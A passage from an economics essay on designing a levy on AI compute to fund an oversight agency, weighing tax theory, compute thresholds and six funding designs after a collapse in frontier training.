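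A halt could raise the agency's costs by making its work harder. Calero argues that chips and algorithms would keep improving while governments held training back, so more companies would be able to afford to build a forbidden model. If the cost of a given model halved every year, a run that costs $1.7 billion today would cost about $210 million after three years. That is roughly what Z.ai, one of the smaller Chinese developers, spent on R&D compute in a single year. Calero adds that a long slowdown could weaken demand for chips and so delay some of the improvement. Unless that effect were strong, inspectors would have more companies to watch in the third year of a halt than in the first, and the levy would still raise no revenue.

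## What the two theories imply for the design of a compute levy

A levy of less than 1 per cent on developers' compute is a fairly cheap way to raise money for oversight, however much harm frontier training does. Raising money through a levy high enough to hold training back is very expensive, so only the harm it prevents can justify it. A government can sometimes set one rate that both raises money and holds training back, but the design has to allow for the differences between compute and carbon.

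### Taxing an input to production

Developers use compute to make models, and other firms use the models to make their own products. *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (Diamond and Mirrlees, 1971) makes the standard case against taxing such inputs. It shows that a government able to set the best taxes on everything consumers buy should leave sales between firms untaxed. Firms pass input taxes on to consumers, so the government could raise the same money by taxing the finished product, without leading firms to make it less efficiently.

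Suppose a developer can build a model with 100 of compute and 50 of engineers' time, for 150 in total, or with 80 of compute and 75 of engineers' time, for 155. A 30 per cent tax on compute raises these costs to 180 and 179, so the developer uses less compute and more engineers' time. The government collects 24, but society spends 5 more on the same model. A tax of 24 on the finished model would have raised the same revenue without the extra spending.

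This argument assumes that production harms nobody else. If each unit of compute causes harm worth 0.3, using 20 fewer units prevents harm worth 6 at a cost of 5, a net gain of 1. Bovenberg and Goulder found that harmless inputs should stay untaxed, while the tax on harmful ones follows the earlier rule of harm divided by the marginal cost of public funds. If that marginal cost is 1.3, a levy of 45 per cent on final training runs is right only if the last dollar of compute causes about 59 cents' worth of harm. There appears to be no estimate of that harm.

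Korinek and Lockwood, who compared a compute tax to a tax on steel, deliberately left this exception out. In their working paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), they treat taxes only as a way to raise money and set aside the harms of AI development, including existential risk. They include taxing harmful activities among their rules for today's economy, but warn that such taxes can raise only limited revenue.

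In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) suggests that the right policy might even be a subsidy. Firms that build chips and models learn things that help other firms, and a technology with so many uses leads to inventions that its makers never profit from. Albrecht is wary of basing policy on such effects in either direction, which seems wise. Many of these benefits come from using AI widely, while the most serious feared harms come from the most capable models. The benefits are therefore a stronger argument against a high tax on all compute than against one on frontier training.

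At the low rates that an oversight agency needs, the objection to taxing inputs is correct but small. The value lost because developers buy less compute is roughly

ε × *R*² ÷ (2 × *B*),

where *R* is the revenue, *B* the base and ε the elasticity. The table uses a budget of $500 million and an elasticity of 2.

| Base, five largest developers | Size | Value lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $8.5 billion | $29 million |
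| All R&D compute | $85 billion | $3 million |
| All compute | $170 billion | $1.5 million |

These losses come on top of the ordinary cost of taxation. If an extra dollar of income tax has an excess burden of 35 cents, raising $500 million that way costs society $175 million. A compute levy probably has that cost too, because it also lowers somebody's real pay or return on investment. But an additional loss of $3 million is hardly a reason to reject the levy.

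The loss grows with the square of the rate, as Albrecht points out, so a high levy on a narrow base can destroy more value than it raises in revenue. If demand for final runs falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a rate of 50 per cent, a levy of 45 per cent raises about $380 million and destroys $1.7 billion of value to developers. To justify that loss, the levy would have to prevent about $4.50 of harm for each dollar collected.

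### New spending and developers' profits

Calthrop (2003), in *On green production taxes*, found that raising a tax on a harmful product normally increases welfare if the existing tax is below the harm, adjusted for the cost of public funds, and the government uses the revenue to cut whichever tax does the most damage per dollar raised.

A levy that pays for new oversight does not meet the second condition, though inspection may do more good per dollar than a tax cut.

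Some of developers' profits may be rents, meaning returns beyond what developers need to keep investing, and a levy can take part of a rent without changing what anyone does. Bento and Jacobsen (2007), in *Ricardian rents, environmental policy and the 'double-dividend' hypothesis*, modelled a tax on a polluting good made with a scarce resource such as coal. The resource's owners absorbed part of the tax. When the government used the revenue to cut taxes on labour, the reform cost the economy nothing, even before counting the benefits of cleaner air, as long as pollution fell by no more than 11 per cent. But the more of the tax the owners absorbed, the less the price of the good rose and the less pollution fell.

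The same conflict would arise with a levy on frontier training. Suppose a run costs $1.7 billion and the finished model is worth $5 billion to its developer. The developer would go ahead even with a levy of 190 per cent, so the levy would raise a lot of money for the agency but would not slow training at all. A chip shortage would have a similar effect on a broad levy, because sellers of scarce computing would absorb much of the charge.

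It is hard to know who earns the rents. Korinek and Lockwood note that chipmakers may earn monopoly profits, which a government could tax without discouraging investment. They also warn that a high return may be a reward for taking risks. Gordon and Patel agree that taxing a true windfall does not discourage investment, but think it would be hard to capture the windfall with today's tax system. A government that only wants revenue should therefore look for rents to tax, while a levy meant to reduce training is more likely to work if developers earn few rents.

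### When one rate is enough

With the straight-line demand used above, the largest cut in compute that a single rate can combine with a yearly budget of *F* is

½ + ½ × √(1 − 8*F* ÷ *B*).

| Yearly budget | Levy on final runs | Levy on all R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 98% | over 99% |
| $500 million | 86% | 99% |
| $1 billion | 62% | 98% |

One rate can thus serve both aims over a wide range. A government that wants to halve final training runs and fund an agency costing $500 million does not need a second instrument. A single rate fails to serve both aims when the base is narrow and the government wants almost no training.

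The table is too generous if developers either train at full scale or stop, because revenue can then drop to nothing without warning.

More efficient training also narrows the range if the aim is to hold capabilities steady. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 3, keeping capabilities at the level that $8.5 billion buys today means allowing only $2.8 billion of training after one year and $0.9 billion after two. If demand otherwise stayed the same, training would have to be cut by 89 per cent by the second year, which is too much to combine with a budget of $500 million. At a factor of 60, the single rate would fail in the first year. Growing demand would delay this, because developers would pay more for each unit of compute they could still use.

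A broader base makes the agency's budget more secure but is an imprecise way to slow training. A single rate on all compute that was high enough to cut final training runs sharply would also make it much more expensive to serve hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI. By Mundell's rule, the government should use a charge or limit on frontier training to control training, and a low fee on a broad base to fund the agency.

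### Where compute differs from carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same climate damage whoever emits it, but Calero is sceptical of tradable compute permits partly because an operation used for frontier research is not interchangeable with one used by a start-up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this distinction with evidence that some efficiency improvements work much better at large scale. Frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller ones have gained far less. A uniform charge set correctly for a frontier developer would therefore probably be too high for a small one.

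The right charge also depends on how harm grows with the size of a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating a system's capabilities by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training compute and its inference compute, the compute used to run it. On that measure, going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ training operations adds as much capability as going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, which takes ten times as many extra operations. If harm rose in proportion to capability, harm per operation would fall as training runs grew, so the charge per operation should fall too. A flat charge is right only if ten times as much compute makes a model ten times as harmful. A rising charge, such as the one Calero proposes, is right only if harm grows faster than compute.

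Developers can also get the same capability with less training by using more computing each time the model is run. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations takes only 10²⁴. The developer's levy would then fall from $13 million, the earlier estimate for a run of 10²⁶ operations, to about $130,000. All the existing compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* surveys apply to training alone, so a levy that copied them would not tax the extra computing done when the model is run.

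A car that burns less fuel does less damage on the same journey, but whether more efficient computing reduces harm depends on which harm the levy is meant to address. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes a tax on each company's operations as a penalty for inefficiency, which makes sense if the aim is to save electricity. If the aim is to limit dangerous capabilities, more efficient training can increase the danger by bringing them within reach of more developers. *The Closing Window* warns that rules based on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. But if *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that many algorithmic advances depend on scale, limiting compute would also slow those advances, and the levy's base would erode more slowly.

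By Weitzman's reasoning, a tax suits carbon, but a limit would suit AI if the danger rises sharply at some level of capability. Deciding where to set that limit is difficult. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support compute thresholds, others consider them a poor proxy for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends them as a pragmatic but indirect proxy, and argues that regulators should be able to revise them quickly. That is a good reason to let a regulator adjust the limit while the legislature sets the agency's fee, which doesn't need to change as often.

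Models already in use also need oversight after their developers stop training new ones, whereas a closed coal plant needs no emissions inspector. Suppose an agency spends $310 million a year on staff and equipment, $10 million on each of 10 new models, and $3 million on each of 30 models already in use, for a total of $500 million. If developers train only one new model the next year, a drop of 90 per cent, the agency's costs fall by only 18 per cent, to $410 million.

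*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that inference takes about four times as much compute as training, and predicts that the gap will widen. A fee on inference would therefore tie part of the agency's income to the models it still has to monitor.

### Six designs after a 90 per cent fall

Suppose the agency needs $500 million a year and raises it with a levy of about 7 per cent on final training runs. Suppose demand for these runs then falls by 90 per cent for other reasons, so that without a levy developers would spend $0.85 billion on them instead of $8.5 billion. The chips no longer needed for these runs sit idle, and developers' other computing does not change. The table uses the same straight-line demand.

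| Design | Agency's yearly income | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| One levy, with the rate raised to bring in as much as possible | $106 million | $0.43 billion |
| Fee of 0.3% on all five developers' compute, plus a separate cap on training | $480 million | $0.84 billion |
| Fixed total, shared in proportion to all compute | $500 million | $0.84 billion |
| Auctioned permits with a minimum price of 10% | $68 million | $0.68 billion |
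| Levy of 7%, plus a reserve fund | $500 million until the fund runs out | $0.73 billion |
| Levy of 7%, plus guaranteed state contributions | $500 million | $0.73 billion |

A levy with a rising rate fails when the agency needs it. No rate can raise more than $106 million from the remaining training, and raising that much would halve that training. Officials who kept increasing the rate to cover the shortfall would soon pass the rate that raises the most revenue and widen the shortfall.

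The broad fee loses little revenue because final runs are a small part of the computing it covers, and it would lose none if developers used the idle chips to serve customers. If all their computing fell by 90 per cent, however, the fee would raise only $50 million. Its most serious weakness is political, because Congress might pass the fee through budget reconciliation but never agree on the cap, which would leave the agency funded but training uncapped.

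A cap with free allowances would let developers keep the scarcity rents, the extra profits that come from restricting supply. Fullerton and Metcalf show that restrictions that raise prices are less efficient when private firms keep these rents. Calero adds that a limit on each company constrains only the leaders, so their rivals can catch up. Replacing the cap with a steep tax on training would avoid giving developers the extra profits, but the government could easily set the wrong rate. The agency's basic budget should not include the tax's revenue, which would disappear if the tax worked.

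A fixed total gives the agency the steadiest income. If developers shared it in proportion to final runs, the charge would rise from 5.9 to 59 per cent of their cost, which is more than any of them would pay under this demand curve. Sharing it in proportion to all compute keeps the charge near 0.3 per cent. Ohio has a similar rule for electricity. Faivre and Cen report that large data centres there must pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Firms cannot save much by cutting back under such a rule, so it protects income but does almost nothing to discourage training. If a developer closed, its competitors would have to pay its share of the fixed total.

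Permits give the government direct control over training, but the agency's income depends on why training fell. In the table, the regulator had been auctioning permits for half of the original $8.5 billion. Once demand collapses, permits are no longer scarce and would sell for nothing without the minimum price. If demand instead stayed high and the regulator issued permits for only a tenth of the $8.5 billion, the auction would raise about $380 million. A more basic objection is that five bidders, perhaps soon only two, are too few for a competitive auction. They could hold their bids down together, or a rich developer could keep a rival from training by buying more permits than it needs.

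A reserve fund can support an agency through a temporary fall in revenue. To cover a gap of $450 million a year for three years, the government would have to save $270 million in each of the five years before. That would require a levy of about 12 per cent instead of 7, which would reduce training by 24 per cent instead of 14 during those five years. The fund would not cover the gap if revenue fell before it was full, and it would only postpone the problem if training never recovered. A legislature may also be tempted to spend a large unused balance.

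Guaranteed state contributions suit a long halt best, because they do not depend on anyone training models. Taxpayers would provide $450 million a year, which would cost society about $585 million if the marginal cost of public funds is 1.3. But a later legislature can repeal the guarantee, and a country that pays a large share of an international agency's budget can withhold its money to influence inspections. Supporters of a levy want to free oversight from yearly politics, and guaranteed contributions do that only as long as governments honor the guarantee.

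There is still a good case for a single simple levy. A fall of 90 per cent looks unlikely while demand for compute is growing severalfold a year, and one modest rate on all R&D compute could fund a large agency while restraining training a little. A uniform rate on R&D also gives developers no reason to disguise final runs as experiments. Albrecht warns that every exemption in a compute tax would become a target for lobbyists, and each extra cap, fund or formula would give them something else to bargain over. Congress could also pass one tax sooner than a package, and it could cover any later $450 million shortfall from general taxation.
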